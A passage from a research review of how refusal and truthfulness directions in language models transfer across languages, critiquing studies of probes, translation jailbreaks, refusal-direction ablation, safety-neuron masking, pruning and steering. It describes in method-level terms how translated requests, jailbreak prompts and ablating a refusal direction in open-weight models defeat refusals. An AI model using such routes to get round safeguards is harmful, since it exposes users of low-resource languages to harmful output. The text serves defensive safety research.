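*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) found much better transfer using linear probes. It studied Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, and an answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. On Hinglish, probes trained on English reached an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.939, and probes trained on Hindi reached 0.939 to 0.991. The Hindi probes did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.044.

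Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some of the content words in the Hindi questions with English ones, so the Hindi probe was trained on near copies of the test questions. This unfair advantage could account for the whole difference between the two probes.

The high scores may have little to do with truth. In every comparison, the English probe did better on Hinglish than on English, where its AUROC was only 0.755 to 0.894. Mistral's answers were marked correct 60.9% of the time in English but less than 1% of the time in Hindi and Hinglish, even though the passage contained the answer. Some of these "hallucinations" may be answers in the wrong language or script, which share no words with the reference. A probe could easily detect the language or script without detecting any factual error. In Mistral, the best Hindi probe at the end of the prompt used activations from layer 2,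 an early layer, which also suggests a surface cue.

In *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), a detector built from a complex ensemble of classifiers performs steadily worse in lower-resource languages. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC on one benchmark is 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English, so these figures may not measure transfer at all.

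### What a probe can read and what the model answers

A model may be bad at judging whether statements are true even when its activations separate the true ones from the false ones. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) measured both this separation and the models' judgments in *Fair Fact-Checking*, using eight models and eight languages. They asked each model whether 1,500 claims were true or false and rated each answer by how much higher the model scored the token "TRUE" than "FALSE". They then trained a probe for each language on half of the claims and tested it on the other half.

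Averaged over the models, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other seven languages. The probe had an AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the others. The most extreme case was Llama-3B in Arabic, where the verdict was close to chance (0.523) but the probe reached 0.871.

The probe's lead over the verdict isn't itself a problem of other languages, because it also exists in English. To isolate the effect of language, one needs to subtract the English lead from the lead elsewhere:

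| Model | English: probe / verdict | Other languages: probe / verdict | Extra lead outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.923 / 0.857 | 0.893 / 0.740 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.927 / 0.834 | 0.857 / 0.704 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.941 / 0.878 | 0.928 / 0.838 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.939 / 0.888 | 0.931 / 0.866 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.928 / 0.860 | 0.911 / 0.833 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.935 / 0.885 | 0.931 / 0.879 | 0.002 |
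| DeepSeek-67B | 0.942 / 0.875 | 0.891 / 0.830 | −0.006 |
| Llama-70B | 0.948 / 0.879 | 0.935 / 0.865 | 0.001 |

(For DeepSeek, the paper's summary gives a verdict of 0.861 outside English, but its scores for the seven languages average 0.830.)

Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.021 of the average gap between English and the other languages to models failing to use information they encode, and 0.026 to weaker encoding. Nearly all of the 0.021 comes from the three smallest models. In the five models with at least 24 billion parameters, unused information contributes at most 0.014 to the gap.

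The probe may also rely partly on the wording of the claims. All of the claims come from 18 simple templates, although the paper describes them as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Three templates, about twin cities, shared borders and official languages, account for almost three quarters of the claims. A probe trained on 750 such claims could learn which names tend to appear in true ones. The paper reports no text-only baseline that would measure this.

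The prompt may have made the verdicts worse. The instructions were in the language of the claim, but the model always had to answer with the English words "TRUE" or "FALSE". Mixing languages this way could partly explain Llama-3B's poor result in Arabic. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one prompt template, so they can't rule this out.

The researchers also tried to correct the verdicts. At up to three layers, they subtracted the other language's mean activation, rotated the result and added the English mean. They calculated the rotation from 750 claims in both languages, to bring the translated claims as close as possible to their English originals. They used truth labels only to choose the layers.

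Shifting the mean and applying a rotation calculated from the same claims in different languages raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859. In Llama-3B, it raised the Arabic AUROC from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation calculated from mismatched claims made the verdicts much worse, so the improvement depends on matching the same facts across languages. Shifting the mean alone gave 43% of the full gain, and rotating alone gave 74%.

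Rotation would not help this much if the languages differed only by an offset, which suggests that their representations are also rotated relative to each other. But the rotation acts on the whole activation, so the result doesn't show that the truth direction in particular is rotated. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the gain can't come from removing noise, because a rotation preserves all the information. However, a rotation can move irrelevant variation out of the directions that later layers use, which would have the same effect as removing it.

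An unrestricted linear map calculated from the same claims lowered the average AUROC from 0.820 to 0.786. Xiao and colleagues had used a similar map successfully, but they only passed its output to a probe. Ahmad and colleagues put their map's output back into the running model, where later layers have to process it. A map that works well enough for a probe may therefore damage the model's behaviour.

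### Is the gap the same as for harmfulness?

Studies of both harmfulness and truth have found models that encode the distinction outside English but don't fully act on it. The models that Aziz and colleagues tested failed to refuse more than half of the harmful prompts in low-resource languages, even though their activations mostly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. For truth, the language-specific part of this gap between encoding and behavior looks much smaller, especially in larger models.

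The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because a refusal rate depends on the model's threshold and AUROC doesn't. Ahmad and colleagues chose AUROC because several models strongly favour one verdict in some languages, which lowers accuracy even if the model ranks the claims well. Computing an AUROC from the model's preference for refusal words would put the two gaps on the same scale.

Ahmad and colleagues tested Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, none of which is a low-resource language. Refusal of harmful prompts drops sharply in low-resource languages, and truthfulness may drop there too. *Truth Knows No Language* evaluated the answers of 12 open models and found them least truthful in Basque, the lowest-resource language it tested, though the differences between languages were smaller than expected. It did not compare the answers with the models' activations.

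None of these studies takes a direction from true and false English statements and tests it on statements in a low-resource language. Li and colleagues include such languages but train a new probe for each. Xiao and colleagues transfer English probes to Khmer and Lao, but those probes detect false premises. Datta also uses English detectors, but they predict whether the model has made a mistake. Marks and Tegmark tested whether adding an English truth direction makes a model treat false English statements as true, but there is no such test with false Swahili statements.

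Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use affirmative and negated statements in both languages, have native speakers check the translations, and report AUROC so that offsets don't affect the score. They should also ask the model about each fact directly in the target language. If the English direction failed only on facts the model couldn't recall in Swahili, the problem would be missing knowledge. If it also failed on facts the model answered correctly, there would be much better evidence that the truth direction differs between the languages.

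## What shared directions explain about jailbreaks by translation

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and the simplest multilingual jailbreak is to translate the request. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's refusals up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites this as early evidence. Newer commercial models are much better at refusing translated requests.

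### How often translated requests succeed now

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave six models 200 harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the shares it marked as unsafe in six of the languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
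| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

The two commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of requests in any language. In its worst language, each open model gave unsafe answers to between 40% and 54% of requests. In Telugu, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was little better than the small one. The judge had a separate label for invalid answers, so garbled text should not inflate these rates.

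*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 with single requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The highest rate of harmful answers was 17.4%, for DeepSeek-V3 in isiZulu, and no other model exceeded 10% in any language. The study used only 47 prompts, so 17.4% is about eight answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

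Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more recent figures. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of single harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative, so some of the failures may contain little harmful help.

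These rates pool seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If the prompts are split evenly, a pooled failure rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language, or 37% in one language and zero in the others. With the app's system prompt, no language could have a failure rate above about 3.3%. None of the seven is a low-resource language, so these figures don't measure how often the model fails in languages such as Yoruba or Amharic.

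### One control, unequal safety

A model can have a single refusal direction for all languages and still refuse much less in some of them, because the direction has no effect if the prompt doesn't activate it. On PolyRefuse, Llama-3.1-8B complies with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. If the model refuses above a fixed threshold, as in the earlier examples, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both languages, the average harmful English prompt scores 2.1 standard deviations above the threshold and the average Yoruba one 0.9 below it. A difference of three standard deviations between the averages would therefore be enough to produce both rates.

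A threshold like this can fit any pair of compliance rates, so the rates are not evidence for it. The lower scores that Aziz and colleagues measured in low-resource languages are better evidence, though low scores may not be the only problem.

Outside researchers can't measure these scores in closed commercial models. Low jailbreak rates in those models may be due to translated prompts now strongly activating a shared refusal direction, but a separate filter could produce the same rates.

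### The consequence for open-weight models

A shared refusal direction makes jailbreaks by translation harder, but it also makes open-weight models easier to attack, because anyone can download one and remove the direction. Removing it does the most damage in languages where it works well, whereas translation works best in languages where prompts fail to activate it.

The ablations by Wang and colleagues imply that a change made without any Thai or Korean data can remove a model's protection for Thai or Korean speakers. Yoruba speakers have less protection even before such a change.

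Safety training in more languages may not stop attackers from disabling refusals by ablating a single direction. If the training works by making harmful prompts in those languages activate the English refusal direction, the new refusals will depend on that direction too. Researchers could test this by training a model to refuse in Yoruba, ablating its English refusal direction, and checking whether it still refuses in Yoruba. Hosted models are less exposed to this attack because their users can send text but can't change the activations.

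Jailbreak prompts can also erase the safety advantage that English has with plain requests. Atil and colleagues found that one such prompt raised the share of unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-14B from 2.0% to 99.5% in English and from 35.5% to 71.0% in Telugu. In longer adversarial conversations with machine-translated prompts, Marx and Dunaiski measured average unsafe-answer rates of 72.7% in English and 45.7% in isiXhosa, where the models more often produced irrelevant or garbled text.

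One would expect this if the jailbreaks disabled a control that all the languages share, leaving differences in how well the model handles each language. But neither study measured activations, so the jailbreaks may work in some other way.

### Safety pathways shared with English

Two studies intervened on parts of the model other than a refusal direction. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that support refusals in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Nepali. For each language, they compared 802 harmful queries and their refusals with 1,000 ordinary queries and their answers.

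In each layer, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the refusals and dropped any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair tended to be active together specifically on harmful queries, or if resetting the first neuron to its average value on ordinary queries had an unusually strong effect on the second. These links make up the language's safety pathways, and those that also occur in English are its shared pathways.

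To test whether refusals depend on these pathways, Miao and colleagues masked them by setting their neurons to their average values on ordinary queries. The table gives the share of harmful prompts outside English that received an unsafe answer, on two sets of translated prompts:

| Model | Prompts | No masking | All pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 60.3% | 52.7% |
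| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 77.4% | 79.0% |

Masking random pathways of the same size changed the rates by less than 3 percentage points. This is strong evidence that refusals in other languages rely partly on components that English refusals also use. The exact effect sizes are harder to interpret because, in Qwen3, masking the shared pathways had a larger effect than masking the full set that contains them. Masking more neurons may also have damaged the model's ability to write a harmful answer.

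Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer before masking and lost more safety under it. The greater loss may partly reflect the ceiling effect that Ivanova corrected for, since the rate of unsafe answers has more room to rise in a safer language. The ceiling effect doesn't apply to the link between sharing and initial safety, but both sharing and initial safety could result from the model handling some languages better.

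Miao and colleagues then translated harmful English queries and their refusals into the other languages and trained on all of them. They updated only the parameters tied to the English pathways, less than 1% of the model. In Llama, this reduced unsafe answers to Swahili AdvBench-x prompts from 48.6% to 1.4%.

As a control, they updated the same number of parameters in random pathways. On MultiJail, this lowered Qwen3's rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while updating the safety pathways lowered it to 8.3%. Llama's rate, however, fell from 31.9% to 9.0% with random pathways and to 5.0% with the safety pathways. About 85% of Llama's improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing the safety pathways.

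The training also helped in languages it didn't include. When the researchers left out each of five languages in turn, Gemma-2-9B's average rate on MultiJail in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

Training on English data alone reduced Gemma's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, but it did not help Qwen3, whose rate apparently rose from 15.2% to 23.4%. The paper may have swapped Qwen3's starting rates for MultiJail and AdvBench-x, since its other results show more unsafe answers on MultiJail. If so, Qwen3's MultiJail rate hardly changed (22.8% to 23.4%).

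The masking results support the idea that languages share refusal machinery. They are only consistent with the narrower idea that languages share a refusal direction. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so using the same neurons in two languages would push the activations along some of the same directions. But Miao and colleagues did not test whether these contributions add up to one refusal direction. They also used data from every language to find the shared pathways, so the masking experiment doesn't show what can be achieved with English data alone.

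### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A successful jailbreak also needs the model to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that make this possible. They gave each weight $W_{ij}$ the score

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

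Setting a weight to zero changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by about $-I(W_{ij})$, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over answers to English AdvBench requests, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining weights with the most negative scores to zero. This pruning removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

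They then tested the models on harmful requests from another dataset, in English and nine machine translations. StrongREJECT, an automated classifier, scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that comply and give specific, relevant information. The table shows average scores before and after pruning:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
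| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 / 0.004 | 0.062 / 0.004 | 0.105 / 0.006 | 0.107 / 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 / 0.011 | 0.050 / 0.010 | 0.056 / 0.009 | 0.077 / 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 / 0.013 | 0.052 / 0.012 | 0.056 / 0.013 | 0.081 / 0.026 |

Pruning lowered scores in all ten languages in every model. The highest remaining score was 0.049, for Swahili in Qwen2.5-32B, down from 0.131. The starting scores were low, so Orgad and colleagues also combined the translations with a known jailbreak prompt. This raised the unpruned models' average scores to between 0.150 and 0.337, and pruning reduced them to 0.002 or less.

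Before pruning, both Qwen models had higher StrongREJECT scores in English than their average for any group of translations. By contrast, Qwen2.5-14B's unsafe-answer rate was 2.0% in English and 39.5% in Swahili. The two studies used different requests and measured different things. A model may comply more often in Swahili but give less useful answers. StrongREJECT may also be less accurate outside English.

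Pruning also made the models refuse more often. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. In English, harmful answers remained rare even when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, so extra refusals don't explain the whole effect. They did not repeat that test in other languages, and their tests of general ability were in English. The lower scores in Swahili could therefore come partly from more refusals or from damage to the model's Swahili.

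The results still show that weights identified from English answers affect harmful output in nine other languages. This supports a shared mechanism for producing harmful answers, but the results don't test the shared refusal direction. In English, Orgad and colleagues could impair harmful generation without impairing refusal, and vice versa. If the two are also separable in Swahili, a Swahili request could fail to trigger refusal and still engage the mechanism that produces harmful answers in English.

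A developer could in principle prune an open-weight model once, using English data, and reduce harmful output in many languages. But further training on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to produce it, and Orgad and colleagues do not present the method as a deployable defence.

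## Using English directions to improve safety in other languages

The English refusal direction is useful to defenders as well as attackers. A developer could use it to make a model refuse in Swahili or Amharic, even with little or no training data in those languages.

### Why adding the direction to every prompt fails

Adding the direction raises the scores of harmless prompts as much as those of harmful ones. In the earlier example of a language with a weaker signal, harmless prompts averaged 0 and harmful ones 1.5, and the model refused any prompt that scored above 1.5, which was 7% of the harmless prompts and 50% of the harmful ones. Adding 1.5 to every score raises refusal of harmful prompts to 93%, the English rate, but the model then also refuses half of the harmless prompts.

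In the language where all scores were 1.5 lower than in English, the same addition would restore the English rates exactly. Adding the direction to every prompt can therefore correct a uniform shift but not a weak signal, and the signal seems to be at least somewhat weak in low-resource languages.

Conditional steering is designed to avoid this drawback by adding the direction only when a classifier, often called a gate, labels the prompt harmful. The steering can then be strong without affecting the harmless prompts that the gate labels correctly.

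A gate has limited benefit if it uses only the score that the later layers already use. In the weak-signal language, a gate that triggers refusal above 0.75 would refuse 77% of harmful prompts and 23% of harmless ones. Adding 0.75 to every score gives the same rates, because both methods lower the model's threshold. To do better, the gate has to use information that the score leaves out. Real models don't refuse at one exact score, though, so greatly raising the scores of selected prompts may be more reliable than slightly raising the scores of all prompts.

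### How the few-shot gate works

Aziz and colleagues built a gate that needs 64 labelled prompts in the target language. For each model, it uses activations from the single layer where they took their pooled harmfulness direction.

They first compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language, and scale each direction to length one. They stack the ten directions in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular axes that describe them. They keep ten axes. Since there are only ten directions to begin with, this loses none of them. If $B$ holds the axes as columns, each prompt's activation becomes ten numbers:

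$$\mathbf{z}(x) = B^\top \mathbf{h}(x)$$

A logistic regression on these numbers gives each prompt a score, $g(x) = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}(x) + c$. It is trained on the high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. A threshold $\tau$ on the score separates the prompts that the gate treats as harmful from the rest. According to the paper's text, this threshold is chosen using the target-language examples, but the written algorithm uses all the training examples, so the 4,000 high-resource prompts would outweigh the 64 new ones. Anyone reproducing the method should check which version the code uses.

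The last step changes the activation according to the gate's decision. With $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ as the pooled harmfulness direction, scaled to length one,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h} + \lambda\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} & \text{if } g(x) > \tau\\[2pt] \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\hat{\mathbf{v}}^\top\mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So the method adds the direction to prompts labelled harmful and ablates it from prompts labelled harmless. The ablation should also prevent some mistaken refusals. The strength $\lambda$ is the upper quartile of the harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones. With the English scores from the example, $\lambda$ is about 4.3, almost three times the strength needed to bring the weak-signal language level with English. Adding the direction to every prompt at this strength would make the model refuse nearly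 everything.

Using the ten axes instead of one seems to help. In low-resource languages, average F1 (a measure that accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms) was 0.810 with ten axes and 0.776 with one. When only a few labelled examples were available, it was also usually better to use them to set a threshold for the high-resource direction than to estimate a new direction.

### How well the gate works

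Aziz and colleagues measure selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. They compare their gate with two earlier methods. CAST adds a vector when a prompt's activation is similar enough to a "condition" vector. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt according to its position along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. All three methods had the same training data. These are averages over three models and six low-resource languages:

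| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Few-shot gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST was therefore no more selective than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer was far less selective. AdaSteer's low figure is partly a result of adapting it to this data. With its own released data, its selectivity averages about 29, still below that of the unmodified models.

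The gate's benefit depends on the model. This table gives its selectivity with and without examples from the target language:

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain needs no target-language data. In Llama, the gate without such data was worse than no gate, and refusal of harmful prompts fell in all six languages, from 32.5% to 24.3% on average. The ablation step probably caused this. If the threshold is too high, the gate labels harmful Swahili prompts as harmless and removes the direction from them, including some that Llama would have refused without the gate. A gate that only added the direction would avoid this, but it would no longer correct mistaken refusals.

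In Llama, calibration examples from one low-resource language are not a reliable substitute for examples from another. Aziz and colleagues found that the classifier's average F1 was 0.628 when the calibration and test languages differed, compared with 0.804 when they matched. In Gemma, the two figures were almost equal.

The average refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%, but some increases were much larger. Qwen's rate rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 7.0% to 15.6% in Khmer. All of these prompts are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, so the rates could be higher for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

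The paper reports that the gate preserves the models' general ability, because scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, hardly changed. But before steering, scores in the four low-resource languages tested were only 23% to 35%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Scores this near chance can't fall much, so the test gives little evidence about whether steering damages the models' Amharic or Yoruba.

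Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. On prompts about sensitive local matters, such as regional separatism, the gate missed about 3%, but Qwen still answered 39% and Llama 50% after the addition. A better threshold would not have helped, because the gate had already labelled these prompts as harmful. The intervention test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models could still discuss separatism harmlessly.

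### Clamping the English direction in African languages

Faruna uses no target-language data and no gate. The method takes a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and raises any score below a chosen level $\alpha$ up to that level:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\; \alpha - \hat{\mathbf{v}}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

This is called clamping. It leaves prompts that already score above $\alpha$ unchanged, so it disturbs strongly harmful prompts less than plain addition does. But if $\alpha$ is higher than every prompt's natural score, every prompt gets a score of $\alpha$, just as ablation gives every prompt a score of zero. The model can then distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones at that layer only by using the rest of the activation.

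English directions can sometimes improve safety in other languages. In Mistral-7B, clamping raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts by 75 percentage points in Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers, while the model refused only 6% of harmless prompts (3 of 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%). In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate for harmful prompts in Igala rose by 49 points, again with 6% of harmless prompts refused. In Yoruba, it rose by 35 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model refused 24% of harmless prompts.

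Llama-3-8B lost nearly all of its harmless answers. The table shows the settings with the largest gains, and adds each gain to the refusal rate that the paper gives for the unmodified model:

| Language | Refusal before | Reported gain | Implied refusal after | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14% | 81 points | 95% | 100% |
| Hausa | 22% | 82 points | 104% | 98% |
| Igbo | 30% | 80 points | 110% | 100% |
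| Igala | 16% | 81 points | 97% | 100% |
| Swahili | 46% | 62 points | 108% | 100% |
| Arabic | 90% | 21 points | 111% | 96% |

Four of the implied rates are impossible, and the paper doesn't explain why. The starting rates and the gains may come from different runs, or some of them may be wrong. The loss of harmless answers is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on this subtraction.

For Llama-3-8B, Faruna proposes replacing the usual direction with a single sparse-autoencoder feature. The paper states that this avoids the collapse, but Faruna didn't count refusals of harmless prompts in that experiment. Faruna instead infers that there were none from a low KL divergence, below 1 nat, between the model's output probabilities before and after steering. The paper's results for Qwen contradict this inference, because the model refused half of the harmless prompts in Hausa when the divergence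 was only 0.49 nats. The divergence also exceeds 1 nat in several of the single-feature settings.

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, has the most impressive gains. Its refusal rate rose by 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, and a manual check found that 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. But the paper doesn't report refusal rates on harmless prompts for this model either, and a model that refused every request would show the same gains. The paper cites "near-zero" KL divergence as evidence that the model kept its abilities, yet the listed values are 2.58 to 3.53 nats, above the paper's own limit of 2.5.

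The checks on general ability in the smaller models are also weak. Faruna tested Mistral's knowledge at a strength of 2, but the model's safety gains came at 25. Even at a strength of 2, the score fell by 0.98 points, more than the maximum drop of 0.35 given in the abstract. The positive results for Mistral and Qwen in Igala are worth trying to reproduce, but the paper is not a sound basis for deployment.

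### The dispute over Arabic

According to the abstract of Faruna's paper, the method fails in Arabic on every model and at every strength. The table above shows a 21-point gain in Llama-3-8B, but the model also refused 96% of harmless prompts, so this is hardly a success. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful Arabic prompts fell from 11% to 1% at the highest strength, and in Llama-3.1-70B it fell by 20 points. Faruna concludes that Arabic safety representations lie in a separate region of the activation space and warns against using English directions for Arabic at all.

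This conflicts with the ablations by Wang and colleagues, in which removing the English direction eliminated most Arabic refusals in all three of their main models. If those refusals had depended on a separate region, they should have survived.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The choice of layer is a more likely one. Faruna clamped Qwen at layer 26 of 28, close to the output, while refusal directions in this model are most similar across languages at layers 15 to 19. But Faruna clamped Llama-3-8B at layer 12 of 32, about where the similarity peaks in Llama-3.1-8B. An unsuitable layer could explain the failure in Qwen, but probably not one in Llama.

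The refusal rates before steering suggest a problem with measurement. Faruna reports that unmodified Qwen refuses 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, while Aziz and colleagues report 82.5% for the same model. The two studies also differ on Yoruba (1% and 43.5%) and Swahili (2% and 22.9%). They use different prompts, and Faruna doesn't explain how the automatic counts identify a refusal. If the counts rely on stock phrases, steering could lower them just by changing how the model words its refusals.

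The text-generation settings may also contribute. Faruna uses a repetition penalty of 2.5, which makes any token that has already appeared much less likely to appear again. Arabic words often consist of several tokens that recur in other words, so a penalty this strong could garble ordinary sentences. Aziz and colleagues do not mention a repetition penalty.

The paper's data give little support to the proposed geometric explanation. The paper measures the distance between two languages as one minus the cosine between their average activations on harmful prompts. These averages include each language's offset, so the distance mostly reflects the language of the text rather than its harmfulness. Even by this measure, Arabic (0.90) is slightly closer to English than Yoruba and Swahili are (both 0.95), and the paper counts steering in Yoruba and Swahili as successful.

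In Arabic, the single sparse-autoencoder feature lowered refusal in Llama-3-8B by 5 points at a strength of 2 and by 83 points at a strength of 8. The English refusal direction may not do the same, because single features are more likely than whole directions to behave differently in another language. Changing the strength can also change what a vector does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so ordinary refusal directions may behave more simply, but a vector that works at one strength may not work at a higher one.

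The evidence that Arabic refusals depend on the English direction is much stronger than the evidence against it. One could settle whether clamping works in Arabic by repeating it in Qwen at layers 15 to 19, with normal text generation and Arabic speakers judging the answers.

### Reading activations without steering

A deployer can use a classifier without steering the model. If the classifier labels a prompt as harmful, the system can return a fixed refusal in the user's language. This avoids cases where the classifier detects a harmful prompt but the model answers it anyway.

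Those cases are common. In Qwen, the gate of Aziz and colleagues labelled 84.5% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages as harmful, but the steered model refused only 62.6% of all such prompts. Returning a fixed refusal to every prompt labelled harmful, with the rest of the method unchanged, would have raised that figure to 87.9%. In Llama it would have risen from 48.0% to 74.2%, while in Gemma it would have barely changed. However, every harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful would then be refused, whereas a steered model still answers some of them.

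The most extensive test across languages is less encouraging. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained activation classifiers in 16 languages other than English, using 200 labelled prompts per language and another 100 to choose the layer. They tested four generative models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate answers.

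Logistic regression worked best with Llama-3.2-3B, reaching an F1 between 0.750 in Arabic and 0.835 in German. Labelling every prompt as unsafe gives an F1 of 0.667 if half of them are. BERT-base, an older encoder trained on English text, scored 0.737 in Thai, not far below Llama's 0.773. Since BERT-base can hardly process Thai, much of the Thai result may come from surface cues or from how often the classifier labels prompts as unsafe. Llama's lead was larger in Russian (0.761 compared with 0.600).

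Ermellino and colleagues trained a new classifier for each language, so these classifiers don't test English directions. None of the languages is low-resource by share of Common Crawl. Their causal test is also circular. They subtracted the classifier's weight vector from the activations of unsafe prompts and found that the same classifier then labelled them safe. Subtracting that vector always lowers the classifier's score, so the test doesn't show that the language model uses the direction.

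Any such classifier should also be tested against translation. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Translation adds delay and can lose local meanings, but it needs no access to activations, so it works with hosted models. Faruna acknowledges that clamping still needs to be compared with translation.

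### Retraining instead

Retraining changes the model permanently and usually requires more data, though newer methods reduce the need for example answers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The student sees a harmful request only in, say, Bengali. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also sees the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's:

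$$\text{minimise}\quad D\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, y_{<t}) \;\|\; p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $C$ is the instruction, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $D$ is the KL divergence. The method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs. It needs translated requests but no model answers written in advance.

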